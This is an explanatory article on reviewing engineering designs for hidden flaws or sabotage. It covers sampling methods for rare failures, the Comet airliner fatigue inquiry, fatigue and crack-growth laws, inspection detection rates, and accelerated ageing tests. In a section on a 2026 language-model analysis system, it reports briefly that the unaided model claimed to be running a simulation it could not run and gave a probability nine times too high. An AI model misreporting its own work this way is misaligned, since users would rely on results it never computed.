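|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2.1 million | 66,000 | Enough computing time |
| Subset simulation | 17,000–43,000 | 7,000–15,000 | Early signs that lead towards the likeliest failures |
| Importance sampling | 440 plus a search | 340 plus a search | Samples centred on the right region |
| FORM | A handful | A handful | A nearly flat boundary and one dominant failure region |

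The bracket is an easy case for importance sampling and FORM because it has two variables, a straight boundary and one way to fail. With a thousand variables, subset simulation would often be the better choice, and it doesn't require guessing beforehand where the failure region is.

### A failure region that the samples never reach

Suppose an adhesive pad holds the toy bracket in place and fails if the highest temperature in 50 years is more than 3.5 standard deviations above its average. The probability of this is 2.3 in 10,000, which raises the sound bracket's true failure probability to about 2.8 in 10,000. An analyst who centres the importance sampling on heavy loads and weak copies will leave temperature at its ordinary distribution, so there is a 90% chance that the pad never fails in 440 runs. The analyst then reports a failure probability of about 4.7 in 100,000 with an apparent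 error of 10%. The true probability is six times higher, but nothing in the output shows that pad failures were missed.

Plain Monte Carlo would have produced about 490 pad failures in 2.1 million runs. Even the 5,000-run screening test has a 69% chance of producing at least one. The efficient methods need fewer runs because they concentrate on known or suspected failures, which is dangerous when a reviewer is looking for a latent flaw. It may be worth reserving some runs for ordinary random sampling to look for unexpected failures.

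FORM can also miss the pad if its search starts in the direction of heavy loads and stops at the first design point it finds. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, advises starting the search from several points. But he mainly criticizes subset simulation, using a series of small problems designed to make it fail.

One example is a system with two components that fails if either component does. The first fails when its variable is five standard deviations above average, and the second when its own is four below. The second failure is far more likely, so the true probability is about 3.2 in 100,000. Subset simulation found this answer when the two margins had simple formulas. Breitung then replaced the second component's margin with a curve that stays almost level until failure is near. The boundary between safe and failed conditions didn't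 change, but the estimate dropped to 2.9 in 10 million, about 110 times too low. In the early rounds, only the first component appeared to be getting closer to failure, so all the samples moved toward that component's failure.

A slender column, for example, hardly bends sideways until the load is close to its buckling load. A reviewer who measures margin by sideways movement would see little change over most of the load range, whereas the ratio of load to buckling load would rise steadily. The choice of measure can therefore decide whether subset simulation finds the failure.

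Repeating the calculation helps only partly. Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran subset simulation 100 times on another of Breitung's problems, with a true value of 3.2 in 100,000. In 77 of the runs, no samples came near the most likely failure, and the estimates were much too low. The other 23 runs tended to give estimates that were too high. The average of all 100 was 2.4 in 100,000, which is fairly close to the true value, but hardly any single run was close. In a problem with four equally likely failure regions, Breitung found all four in only 9 of 50 runs. He points out that combining runs would still give too low an estimate if some had missed a region.

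These are two-variable mathematical constructions chosen because the method fails on them, so they don't show how often it fails on real designs. *Subset sampling method*, a documentation page for the OpenTURNS software library, nevertheless gives users the same warning and recommends drawing on any physical insight into the system. Breitung goes further and would use subset simulation only when another method can confirm the result.

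Kinnear and DiazDelaO propose a partial remedy. Their version divides the space of conditions into separate areas when the samples suggest it should, and continues independently in each. The search can then keep a promising area even if another looks closer to failure at first. They report that their version is less likely than the original to miss important regions, though the user has more settings to choose.

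Other researchers use machine learning to decide where to sample. A surrogate model is an approximation that they fit to a limited number of slow simulations. It is fast enough to run on millions of samples, but an error near the limit state directly changes the number of failures counted. A normalizing flow is a neural network that transforms a simple random distribution into a complicated one while keeping track of the probability density, which importance sampling needs to calculate its weights.

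*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (September 2026) combines several flows in a sampler for systems with complex failure regions. Among the earlier methods it describes, REIN trains a flow to act as a nearly ideal sampling density, and NOFIS trains a sequence of flows on progressively rarer events, similar to subset simulation. Such samplers can follow irregularly shaped failure regions. But a flow still has to learn from simulated conditions, and if the training never comes near the adhesive pad's temperature limit, the flow may not sample there.

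### When the inputs are wrong

Every figure for the toy bracket so far uses a bell curve for the load in place of the Gumbel distribution. Using the Gumbel distribution instead, with the same average load of 50 kN and standard deviation of 10 kN, raises the sound bracket's failure probability from 4.7 in 100,000 to 1.6 in 1,000. This 33-fold increase makes the probability slightly higher than the flawed bracket's was under the bell curve. A reviewer who compares a calculated probability with a fixed target could easily mistake a difference in load models for a difference in strength.

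Comparing two designs under the same load model is safer, though the ratio between their failure rates shrinks when the model has a heavier tail. Under the Gumbel curve, the flawed bracket fails 7.2 times in 1,000, which is 4.6 times as often as the sound one instead of 32 times. The heavier tail makes both brackets more likely to fail from an extreme load alone, so their difference in resistance has less influence.

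A heavy tail can also send the search in the wrong direction. Breitung tested subset simulation on a variable that follows a bell curve up to 3.5 standard deviations and has a much heavier tail beyond that. The nearest failure lay in the direction of the heavy tail, but the samples moved another way because nothing near the average gave any sign of it.

An analyst can also underestimate the chance of failure by treating loads as independent when they tend to peak together. Suppose the 50 kN load is the sum of two equal parts, one from the pump's vibration and one from pressure surges in the pipe. If the two are independent and each has a standard deviation of 7.07 kN, their total has a standard deviation of 10 kN. A correlation of 0.5 between them would raise that to 12.2 kN and the sound bracket's failure probability to 3.2 in 10,000, nearly seven times the original figure. Separate records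 of each load would look the same in both cases. An analyst can also make the opposite error and assume that loads peak together when they don't, as in the Citicorp Center calculations.

An error in the simulator is harder to find, because every run repeats it. Suppose the flawed bracket has its full resistance of 100 kN at room temperature but only 88 kN when hot, and that it runs hot in service. If the simulator leaves out temperature, it will give both brackets a failure probability of 4.7 in 100,000. Two million runs would estimate that figure precisely, but it would still be wrong for the flawed bracket. Beck and Zuev distinguish this problem from uncertainty about the numbers in a model. An analyst who is unsure how stiff a joint is can treat stiffness as one more random variable and use the same methods. There is no equally simple treatment for behaviour that the model leaves out.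 A physical test of a hot bracket or a simulator built on different assumptions might expose the omission, but somebody would first have to suspect that temperature matters.

Because of such doubts, Breitung asks whether analysts really need a probability, since "Everybody knows that the numbers are wrong anyway". He would rather engineers investigated the shape of the limit state. This is sensible advice for a reviewer hunting for flaws. The failure probability of a design with an unknown flaw is hard to trust to within a factor of ten, but its design points show which combinations of load and weakness are closest to breaking it, and the reviewer can examine those one at a time. Searching for conditions missing from the model is a separate problem.

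### An AI system that does the analysis

In July 2026 Jeon and colleagues described a system of language models that carries out this kind of analysis from a plain description of the problem. One model extracts the random variables and the limit state, another chooses a method, and a third writes the code. An ordinary program, rather than a language model, then runs the code to produce the failure probability, and a final model explains the result. The user can correct the process at several points, for instance by choosing a different method.

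The researchers tested the system on 20 problems they had written themselves, covering beams, columns, slopes and offshore structures, with between 2 and 30 random variables. Reference answers came from large Monte Carlo runs, or from subset simulation for the two rarest failures. The system gave an answer to all 20, with a median error of 3.8% in the failure probability. For comparison, the researchers gave the same problems to the main language model, Gemma 4, without tools or extended reasoning, and its median error was 76.6%. In one case the model wrote that it was running a simulation, which it could not do, and gave a probability almost nine times too high.

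Two errors were much larger than the median, and both came from FORM. For a bridge girder with correlated loads, the system calculated a failure probability of 1.2 in 1,000, when the reference was 23 in 1,000. FORM treated the strongly curved limit state as flat, which made the probability about 19 times too low. The unaided model came closer to the reference on that problem. For an offshore structure with ten variables, FORM gave a probability about eight times too low.

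Choosing the method was the weakest step. The system sorts problems into those suited to FORM and its relatives, those needing plain Monte Carlo, and those needing advanced sampling. Without special training, the models chose FORM for most problems, even though their instructions explained when it fails. The researchers then trained a small version of Gemma 4 on 150 examples, which raised its accuracy from 40% to 65%. They acknowledge that with 20 test problems, this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.125). Wrong choices made some answers too high and others too low. When the untrained model chose the method, two answers were more than four times too high. In a design review, an overestimate like that could cause a false alarm, and an underestimate like the bridge girder's could let a flaw through.

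The system can refine a FORM result with SORM or importance sampling, which might have corrected the girder result, but the researchers didn't test that feature. They also didn't compare their system with the strongest commercial models, and the poor results of the unaided Gemma 4 are weak evidence of how those models would do. The problems all had limit states that a short formula could express, and none required a finite-element simulation.

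The larger limitation for sabotage review is that the problem descriptions supplied the loads, their distributions and the failure condition. The system asks for missing or ambiguous entries, such as the distribution of a variable the user has named, but the tests did not measure whether it would ask about a load the user never mentioned.

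## Why does a strength test miss a fatigue flaw, and what finds it?

The toy bracket's failure probabilities came from comparing a load with a fixed resistance. Fatigue lowers resistance with each load cycle, and a strength test on a new part can't measure how fast.

Fatigue usually starts where the stress is highest, for example at the edge of a hole, a sharp corner or a scratch. The part as a whole springs back after each load, but at such a point a few grains of metal slip slightly and don't fully return. After many cycles a tiny crack forms, which engineers call initiation. Each later cycle opens the crack and lengthens it a little, until the remaining metal can't carry an ordinary load and the part suddenly breaks.

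The simplest way to predict a fatigue life ignores the crack. Engineers load many samples at different stress levels, count the cycles until each one fails, and fit the stress-life relation:

N = C / S^m

N is the number of cycles to failure, and S is the stress range, meaning the highest stress in a cycle minus the lowest. C is a constant for the material and the type of detail, and m describes how steeply life falls as S rises. The value of m is about 3 for many welded joints and can be 10 or more for smooth parts.

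In a toy example with m = 5, a flaw that raises the local stress by 15% divides the life by 1.15⁵ = 2.01, so the life halves. The same flaw lowers a safety factor of 2.00 only to 2.00 ÷ 1.15 = 1.74, which still passes a required factor of 1.4. With m = 10, the flaw would remove three quarters of the life, and the safety factor would still fall only to 1.74.

A physical strength test might show even less difference. When ductile metal reaches its limit at one highly stressed point, it stretches there and the surrounding metal takes the extra load. The breaking load then depends mostly on the average stress across the part, so the sound and flawed brackets might break at almost the same load.

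Real parts experience a mixture of large and small loads. Miner's rule adds up the fraction of life that each kind uses:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of cycles at the first stress level, and N₁ is the number that would cause failure if every cycle were at that level. The other terms have the same form for the other levels. The rule predicts failure when D, the damage sum, reaches 1.

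Suppose the toy bracket goes through 500,000 ordinary cycles and 5,000 cycles at twice the stress each year. It could survive 40 million ordinary cycles alone. With m = 5, doubling the stress divides the life by 32, so it could survive 1.25 million of the heavier cycles. Each year adds 0.0125 + 0.004 = 0.0165 to the damage sum, D, which reaches 0.33 after a design life of 20 years. The predicted life is about 61 years. The 15% rise in stress increases the 20-year sum to 0.66 and cuts the predicted life to 30 years. A reviewer who only checks that D stays below 1 over the design life will pass both brackets.

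To follow the crack itself, engineers use the Paris law:

da/dn = A × (ΔK)^p, with ΔK = Y × S × √(πa)

The left side is the growth in crack length a per cycle. ΔK, the stress intensity range, measures how hard each cycle pulls at the crack's tip. Y accounts for the shape of the part and the crack, while A and p are constants measured for the material, with p often 3 or 4 for metals. The law covers the middle of a crack's growth. It is less reliable for very short cracks, and it underestimates growth just before the final break.

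A longer crack grows faster because ΔK increases with a. If p is 4 and Y is constant, growth per cycle is proportional to a², and the number of cycles left before the crack reaches its critical length a_c is proportional to

1/a − 1/a_c

In a toy example, a crack starts at 0.5 mm and breaks the part at 50 mm. By the time it reaches 5 mm, 91% of its growth life is over. A flaw that raises the stress by 15% makes the crack grow 1.15⁴ = 1.75 times as fast, which also gives an inspector less time to find the crack.

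### The Comet's fatigue test

The Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, entered service in 1952 as the first jet airliner to carry passengers. At cruising height, the pressure in its cabin exceeded the pressure outside by 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), a difference engineers called P. The rules required a cabin to survive a proof test at 1.33P without permanent deformation. De Havilland tested to 2P. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), one reason was that the company, like the regulator, believed a cabin that survived 2P undamaged would not fail from fatigue at P.

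De Havilland pressurised a 26-foot front section of the Comet's cabin to between one and two times its working pressure about 30 times, and then to slightly over working pressure another 2,000 times. In 1953, when British engineers had begun to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins, the company put the same section through about 16,000 more cycles at working pressure. The test ended after a total of about 18,000 cycles, when a crack spread from a window corner. De Havilland expected a Comet to make about 10,000 pressurised flights, so the margin looked ample.

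On 10 January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Another broke up near Naples on 8 April, killing 21. The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government research centre, then submerged a third Comet, G-ALYU, in a water tank. It repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in the cabin to imitate flights, and bent the wings as gusts would. The cabin burst after a total of 3,060 real and simulated flights.

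| Comet cabin | Loading | Pressure cycles |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | Pressure only, after about 30 overloads of up to 2P | About 18,000 at failure |
| G-ALYR, a later research test | Pressure only | 6,042 when the first crack was close to bursting the cabin |
| G-ALYU, RAE tank test | Pressure and wing loads, with occasional proof tests at 1.33P | 3,060 at failure |
| Elba aircraft | Airline service | 1,290 at break-up |
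| Naples aircraft | Airline service | 900 at break-up |

After the tank test, RAE engineers glued strain gauges near the window corners and estimated a stress of 43,000 psi at the edge under normal pressure. De Havilland thought this couldn't be right, because its own test section had survived twice that pressure (2P). By the RAE's estimate, the stress at 2P would have been 86,000 psi, about 30% more than the metal could bear.

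The court's technical advisers explained the paradox. As the pressure approached 2P, the metal at the corners stretched permanently instead of reaching 86,000 psi. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and compressed the stretched spots. Suppose, for illustration, that this left 15,000 psi of compression. In later cycles the stress there would go from −15,000 to 28,000 psi, whereas in a new cabin it would go from zero to 43,000. The range is the same, but a crack grows more slowly when compression holds it shut for part of each cycle. Airline Comets lacked this protection because they had never been pressurized to 2P. The strength test had therefore lengthened the fatigue life of the one specimen that de Havilland later used to measure it.

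It is less certain how much of the 18,000 cycles came from this effect. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the long life "in large part" to the overloads. The court more cautiously called them at least a partial explanation and said there could be no direct proof. The test section also had a stiff bulkhead close to its windows, which could have changed the stresses there, and its loading was simpler. When G-ALYR was later tested under pressure loads alone, its first crack became critical at about twice the life of G-ALYU. Normal variation between cabins could explain some of the rest.

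De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the court that he had known an overload might lengthen the fatigue life, but had thought the margin was large enough anyway. The court considered this reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. By July 1956 British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests. Anyone reviewing a fatigue result for any design similarly needs to know the specimen's full history, because an earlier overload that looks like evidence of toughness may have made the result worthless.

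### How scatter hides a shorter life

Nominally identical parts have very different fatigue lives, because small differences in thickness, surface and workmanship affect when a crack starts. At high stress, the longest life is at least nine times the shortest, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation. At the inquiry, Tye, the regulator's chief technical officer, took 3,000 flights as a fair average and thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail after only about 1,000. Walker, head of structures at the RAE, replied that the lives of the two aircraft and the tank-tested cabin differed by a factor of just over three, well within the usual range. But one tank test couldn't show whether G-ALYU's cabin was typical, strong or weak. Tye had no other cause to suggest, and the court accepted fatigue largely because the Elba wreckage showed signs of it and investigators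 had eliminated the alternatives.

A nine-to-one range in life can hide the toy bracket's flaw. Suppose this range covers the middle 95% of copies and the logarithm of life follows a bell curve. If an engineer tests one sound and one flawed bracket to failure, the flawed one will last longer 19% of the time, even though its typical life is half as long. The engineer would need to test about eleven copies of each to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

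In a real review the engineer has only one design, and so has to test it against its required life. The next table assumes the typical lives of 61 and 30 years from the damage sums, a design life of 20 years, and a test that rejects the design if any specimen breaks too early.

| Length of test (toy example) | Catch rate, flawed design | False-alarm rate, sound design |
|---|---|---|
| One design life | 23% | 2% |
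| Two design lives | 70% | 22% |
| Three design lives | 90% | 49% |

Testing a single specimen is not a good test, however long it runs. If the specimen fails, a reviewer can at least see where the crack started and investigate. But a pass after one design life is very weak evidence that the design has no fatigue flaw. Similarly, a single flight of a sabotaged propeller in *dr0wned* gave little idea of how long such propellers typically last.

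The figures also show that a flaw can be dangerous even if most parts with it outlast their design life. If a company installs 100 flawed brackets, about 23 will break before year 20, the first probably around year eight.

Regulators can allow for scatter by requiring more cycles or higher loads. In June 1953, seven months before the Elba accident, the British regulator proposed 15,000 cycles at a pressure above P. The cycles were meant to represent the aircraft's whole life, and the extra pressure was meant to cover variation between cabins. Raising the stress shortens the test, but interpreting the result then requires knowing m, and a large enough overload could cause the same permanent stretching as de Havilland's strength test did.

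### Finding the stress and the loads that matter

De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 psi near the window corners. The court didn't regard this as inconsistent with the RAE's 43,000 psi, because the company's figure was an average over two or three inches of metal and the RAE's was a peak. The average was good enough for a strength check, but a peak 1.54 times the average would divide the fatigue life by about 8.5 if m were 5. A reviewer needs to know how large an area a reported stress is averaged over, and may have to recalculate it with a finer simulation around each hole and corner.

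A fatigue crack may not start where a stress map shows the peak. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes the test of G-ALYR, in which cracks appeared at sixteen corners of windows and escape hatches. All of them started at holes for the rivets that attached reinforcement, where the general stress was only about half its peak at the edge of the opening. A hole with a sharp countersunk edge might have tripled the stress locally, to roughly 60,000 psi, and rubbing between the parts probably helped to start the cracks. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows a later version with rounded windows that also cracked from its rivet holes.

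Strain gauges can also miss stresses. The RAE fixed them to the outside of the skin, but a later analyst, Swift, pointed out that the skin also bent, which would have made the stress on the inside significantly higher. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) adds that designers would not have calculated this bending then or for some time after. The tank test still accounted for it, because a real cabin bends whether or not anyone has modeled the bending. When the flaw is unknown, the main advantage of a full-scale fatigue test is that it can expose a stress the reviewer did not think of, as long as the specimen matches the product and the loads are realistic.

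The US Air Force learned separately that a strength test can miss a fatigue flaw. It accepted the Boeing B-47 bomber on the basis of a static test in 1950, followed by a limited survey of flight loads that concentrated on high loads. In March and April 1958 it lost four of the aircraft to fatigue, two of them after fewer than 1,300 flight hours. It responded with an emergency programme to inspect and strengthen more than 1,600 bombers (Wanhill et al.). It then began a permanent structural integrity programme with separate branches for fatigue tests, mission profiles and recordings of loads in service.

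Those recordings are useful because a damage sum can be wrong even when every stress is right. Suppose the toy bracket experiences 20,000 heavy cycles a year, not the 5,000 in its design file. The extra cycles raise the total by only 3% but reduce the predicted life from 61 years to 35. The bracket would still pass a strength test, since no single load is larger than expected. A reviewer can find the error by comparing the file's load spectrum, which lists how many cycles occur at each load level, with measurements from similar equipment.

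Simplifying the load spectrum can also make a test overestimate fatigue life. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that the usual simplifications in full-scale testing were likely to have this effect. Cracks in the aircraft G-ALYU, which was tested under wing loads as well as pressure, grew about four times as fast as those in G-ALYR, though some of the difference may have been scatter, since there were only two aircraft. Even the G-ALYU test left out engine vibration and the loads from take-off and landing. Walker suggested that its 3,060 flights might correspond to about 2,500 in service.

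### Inspecting while the crack grows

De Havilland designed the Comet on the safe-life principle, which assumes that a part will develop no significant crack during a set period of service. After the Comet accidents, airliner designers moved towards fail-safe structures, in which other members can carry the load if one breaks, and damage is easy to find before it becomes dangerous. Damage tolerance combines the two approaches. The Air Force adopted it after an F-111 lost a wing in 1969 because of an undetected flaw in the metal.

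A damage-tolerance analysis assumes that the new part already contains a crack. The analyst chooses a size that an inspection could plausibly miss, uses a growth law to calculate how many cycles the crack will take to reach its critical length, and schedules inspections often enough to allow several chances of finding it before then. This protects well against flaws that make cracks start early, because the analysis doesn't count on cracks taking a long time to form. It protects less well against flaws that make cracks grow faster or break the part at a shorter length, unless the analyst has accounted for those effects.

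A crack's route can matter as much as how fast it grows. Swift calculated that the Comet's basic shell could have tolerated a large, easily visible crack that ran midway between certain cutouts in the frames, but that a crack of the same length along the line of the cutouts would have destroyed it. An analysis of only the safer route would have missed this danger.

How likely an inspector is to find a crack depends mainly on its size. Engineers describe this with a probability-of-detection curve, and one common form is

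POD(a) = 1 / (1 + (a₅₀/a)^k)

where a is the crack's length, a₅₀ the length that inspectors find half the time, and k the steepness of the curve. With toy values of a₅₀ = 5 mm and k = 2, inspectors would find 20% of cracks 2.5 mm long, 50% at 5 mm and 80% at 10 mm. To measure a real curve, organisers give inspectors specimens with known cracks, mixed with uncracked ones to count false alarms, much as in a sabotage evaluation. They need a fairly large set. If inspectors find all 29 of 29 cracks of one size, the organisers can claim with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 90%, because a method with a lower rate would manage this less than 5% of the time.

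Growth rate determines how many chances the inspectors get. One crack in G-ALYR was 0.2 inches long when the researchers first saw it and became critical 794 cycles later. Suppose an airline inspected that corner every 250 flights, and that each inspection independently had a 70% chance of finding the crack. There would be time for three inspections, and all three would miss it with a probability of

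0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

If the crack grew three times as fast, it would become critical in about 265 flights. That usually leaves time for one inspection, so the probability of missing the crack would rise to 30%, eleven times as high as before, with the same schedule and equally skilled inspectors. At six times the speed, the crack would become critical in 132 flights. Nearly half of such cracks would appear and burst the cabin between two inspections, and the overall miss rate would be about 63%. Increases this large are plausible, because a measured crack in G-ALYU grew two to six times as fast as those in G-ALYR.

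The 2.7% is also optimistic because it assumes that every inspection has the same chance of finding the crack. A growing crack is hardest to find at first. If inspectors check it at 2.5, 5 and 10 mm, the toy curve gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8% that they miss it all three times. Treating the inspections as independent is also a strong assumption. Suppose that one crack in ten is under a plate where nobody can see it, and that inspectors find the rest often enough to keep the overall detection rate at 70% per inspection. Three inspections would then miss 11% of cracks, and a hundred would still miss 10%.

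Conditions for finding cracks in the G-ALYR test were unusually favourable, because the researchers knew that cracks would appear at the corners, had removed the paint there and inspected the corners often. Even so, one crack was 3.4 inches long and had reached the next frame before anyone found it. By the time a crack was 0.25 inches long, about 90% of the fatigue life had gone. Some cracks later grew almost instantaneously, including one that went from 7.1 inches to about 12 feet in a single pressure cycle. The researchers doubted that airline staff would have detected such cracks so early, and recommended partly pressurising the cabin during inspections to open the cracks.

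### What one damage sum leaves out

Miner's rule predicts the same damage whatever order the loads come in, but real damage depends on the order. A few heavy cycles early in a part's life may start a crack that ordinary cycles can then extend, even if the ordinary cycles alone would never start one. If the heavy cycles come at the end, the ordinary cycles before them had no crack to extend.

Miner's rule can predict that overloads shorten a part's life when they actually lengthen it. With m = 5, one cycle at 2P counts as much as 32 at P, so the 30 overloads on de Havilland's test section would have counted as at most 960 ordinary cycles and slightly shortened the predicted life. According to the court's advisers, the overloads probably lengthened the actual life. An overload in the opposite direction can shorten the life by leaving tension at the corner instead of compression, and the damage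 sum doesn't account for either effect.

Corrosion causes damage that counting load cycles misses. It can make pits where cracks start, and a corrosive liquid can speed up crack growth, often more when cycles are slow because the liquid has longer to act during each one. The damage sum doesn't include how long the cycles take, so half a million cycles over two weeks in a laboratory add as much to it as half a million over a year at sea. Ageing from heat and humidity needs separate tests.

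For these reasons, parts under varied loads often fail at a calculated sum far from 1. If a bracket might fail at D = 0.5, the sound toy bracket still has some reserve after 20 years, with a sum of 0.33, but the flawed one has none, with a sum of 0.66. A reviewer who relies on the sum should set the limit well below 1, then recalculate the sum with a higher local stress and more heavy cycles to see how quickly the reserve disappears. If the true stress is 10% higher than assumed, the true sum is about 60% higher when m is 5.

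Comparing the damage sum with a Paris-law calculation may not reveal an error, because both use the stress range S, which engineers often take from the same simulation. If that simulation underestimates the stress at a rivet hole by 15%, the damage sum will be too low and the predicted crack growth too slow, so both calculations will overestimate the part's life. A reviewer needs at least one check that doesn't depend on that simulation, such as strain measurements on a real part or a fatigue test on a specimen that has never been overloaded.

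## How far can an accelerated test stand in for years of service?

Slow processes such as corrosion and creep can wear out a part that never carries a heavy load. Plastics and adhesives weaken as oxygen and water react with them, surfaces that rub together wear away, and the output of electronic components drifts. A flaw that speeds up one of these processes may have no visible effect in a short test, and few manufacturers can run a test for a part's whole design life. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a satellite programme with eight months to test components that should last 10 or 15 years.

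An accelerated test ages the part faster than normal service would. The acceleration factor is the number of hours of normal service that one test hour represents for a given failure mechanism. Sometimes using the product more often is enough. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, its median life would be about ten months, an acceleration factor of 14. This works if the bearing ages only while it runs and if constant running doesn't change how it wears. Neither condition is certain, because some products also deteriorate while idle, and some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster.

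### Turning hours in an oven into years

Running a machine more often does little to speed up a chemical reaction that continues day and night, but heat usually does. A reaction needs a minimum energy, called the activation energy, and more molecules have that energy when the material is hot. The Arrhenius relationship gives the reaction rate as

rate = c × exp(−E / kT)

Here E is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin), and c is a constant for the material. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate in service gives the acceleration factor:

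AF = exp[(E / k) × (1/T_service − 1/T_test)]

Suppose a part runs at 55°C (328.15 K) and engineers test it at 125°C (398.15 K). Then 1/328.15 − 1/398.15 is 0.000536. Dividing by k gives 6.22, so the acceleration factor is exp(6.22 × E).

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Service represented by 1,000 test hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | Just under 9 months |
| 0.6 eV | 42 | 4.8 years |
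| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.8 eV | 145 | 16.5 years |

Suppose a part normally ages by a reaction with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, and a latent flaw adds a reaction with an activation energy of 0.3 eV. Passing a 1,000-hour heat test then covers nearly nine years of normal aging but less than nine months of the flaw's reaction. For a process that heat doesn't affect, it covers only six weeks. Engineers can therefore draw conclusions from a pass only about mechanisms whose acceleration they know.

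Even for a known mechanism, an error of 0.1 eV in the activation energy nearly doubles or halves the acceleration factor. Escobar and Meeker's review describes an adhesive-bonded component designed for use at 50°C, with an activation energy estimated from experience at between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. The acceleration factor for a test at 120°C could therefore be from 13 to 46. The review also quotes the reliability engineer R. A. Evans, who thought factors of 10 reasonable but said that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination".

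Textbook problems often use acceleration factors far above 10. In an example from Maghsoodloo's university notes (2014), ten bonds between two metals fail after an average of 190 hours at 100°C. With the notes' activation energy of 0.90 eV, the formula gives a factor of about 1,140 and an average life of 25 years at 25°C. At 0.80 eV, the same failures would imply an average life of 11 years.

Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures. ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius-Exponential Model* reproduces a textbook data set in which two units failed at each of three temperatures. Their average lives were 2,461 hours at 85°C, 1,697 at 100°C and 1,094 at 115°C. The Arrhenius relationship predicts a straight line when the logarithm of life is plotted against the inverse of absolute temperature, and the slope gives an activation energy of 0.323 eV. Extending the line to 35°C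 gives an average life of about 13,600 hours, or a year and a half. But no units were tested below 85°C, so the data can't show whether the line stays straight down to 35°C.

### Raising the voltage or the humidity

For stresses other than heat, engineers often use the inverse power relationship:

AF = (S_test / S_service)ⁿ

S can be a stress such as voltage or pressure, and n is found by experiment. The stress-life relation for fatigue has the same form. *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* (2026) still describes the Arrhenius and inverse power models as the two most often used.

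In one example from Escobar and Meeker, engineers tested a new generator insulation designed for 120 volts per millimetre. They put 15 specimens at each of five levels between 170 and 220 volts per millimetre and ran the test for 6,480 hours. The estimated exponent n was about 9, which gives an acceleration factor of 23 at the lowest level. None of the 15 specimens at that level failed. The 6,480 hours at that level represent 17 years of service if n is 9, but 8.5 years if n is 7 and 34 years if n is 11.

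Corrosion usually needs moisture as well as warmth. Heating air without adding water lowers its relative humidity, so a corrosion flaw may stay almost inactive in a hot, dry oven. The engineers have to raise the humidity too and use a separate acceleration factor for it.

### How failures spread out over time

An average life doesn't show how many parts will fail early. Engineers commonly describe the spread with the Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts that have failed by time t is

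F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]

The scale η is the time by which 63% of copies have failed, and β is the shape. If β is below 1, the failure rate falls with age, as it does when a few badly made copies break early. If β equals 1, the rate is constant and the distribution is exponential. If β is above 1, the rate rises with age, as it does when parts wear out. The Weibull distribution has a theoretical basis similar to that of the extreme-value curves for yearly loads, because it can describe a part that has many similar weak points and fails when the first one gives way.

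As a toy example, suppose a plastic seal has a β of 3 and an η of 60 years, and a flaw makes it age twice as fast, which reduces η to 30 years. Over a design life of 20 years, 3.6% of sound seals and 26% of flawed ones will fail. If the seal ages through a reaction with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, testing it at 125°C instead of 55°C divides η by 78 and leaves β unchanged. In a 1,000-hour test, only 0.3% of sound seals and 2.5% of flawed ones would then fail. The test would need to last about 2,260 hours to represent the design life, and even then a single flawed seal would have a 74% chance of passing.

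A Weibull distribution plots as a straight line with slope β on suitable axes. Accendo Reliability's *SOR 725 Common Slope Assumption* advises engineers to check that the slopes match at every stress level, because different slopes almost certainly mean that the extra stress has created a different failure mechanism. This check is useful, but fatigue is an exception. Fatigue lives are typically less scattered at high stress, according to Escobar and Meeker, so the slopes can differ even when the mechanism is the same. Slopes are also hard to estimate from a handful of failures.

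The ReliaWiki calculation fixes β at 1, which means an exponential distribution, though its data suggest a much higher value. The two lives at each temperature are within 14% of each other. If β were 1, the chance of three pairs matching so closely would be about 1 in 20,000. The choice of β hardly affects the average life but does affect early failures. With a β of 1, nearly 10% of units would fail in the first tenth of the average life, compared with less than 0.1% for a β of 3.

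### When the test changes how the part fails

*Pitfalls of accelerated testing* (Meeker and Escobar, 1998) raises serious concerns about extrapolating from harsh tests to ordinary use. A harsh test can hide the failure that matters. Another toy seal, for example, wears out after exactly 30 years through a reaction with an activation energy of 0.7 eV. A latent flaw adds an independent 0.3 eV reaction that breaks the seal after five years.

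| Temperature (toy example) | Time until ordinary ageing breaks the seal | Time until the flaw breaks the seal |
|---|---|---|
| 55°C, normal service | 30 years | 5 years |
| 85°C | 3.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 125°C | 4.6 months | 9.3 months |

At 125°C the flawed seal breaks from ordinary ageing at the same time as a sound one would. The engineer sees the expected failure at the expected time and approves a seal that will last only five years. Running the test for longer wouldn't help, since the specimen is already broken. The flaw breaks the seal before ordinary ageing does only at temperatures below about 103°C, and a test at 85°C would take two years to reveal it.

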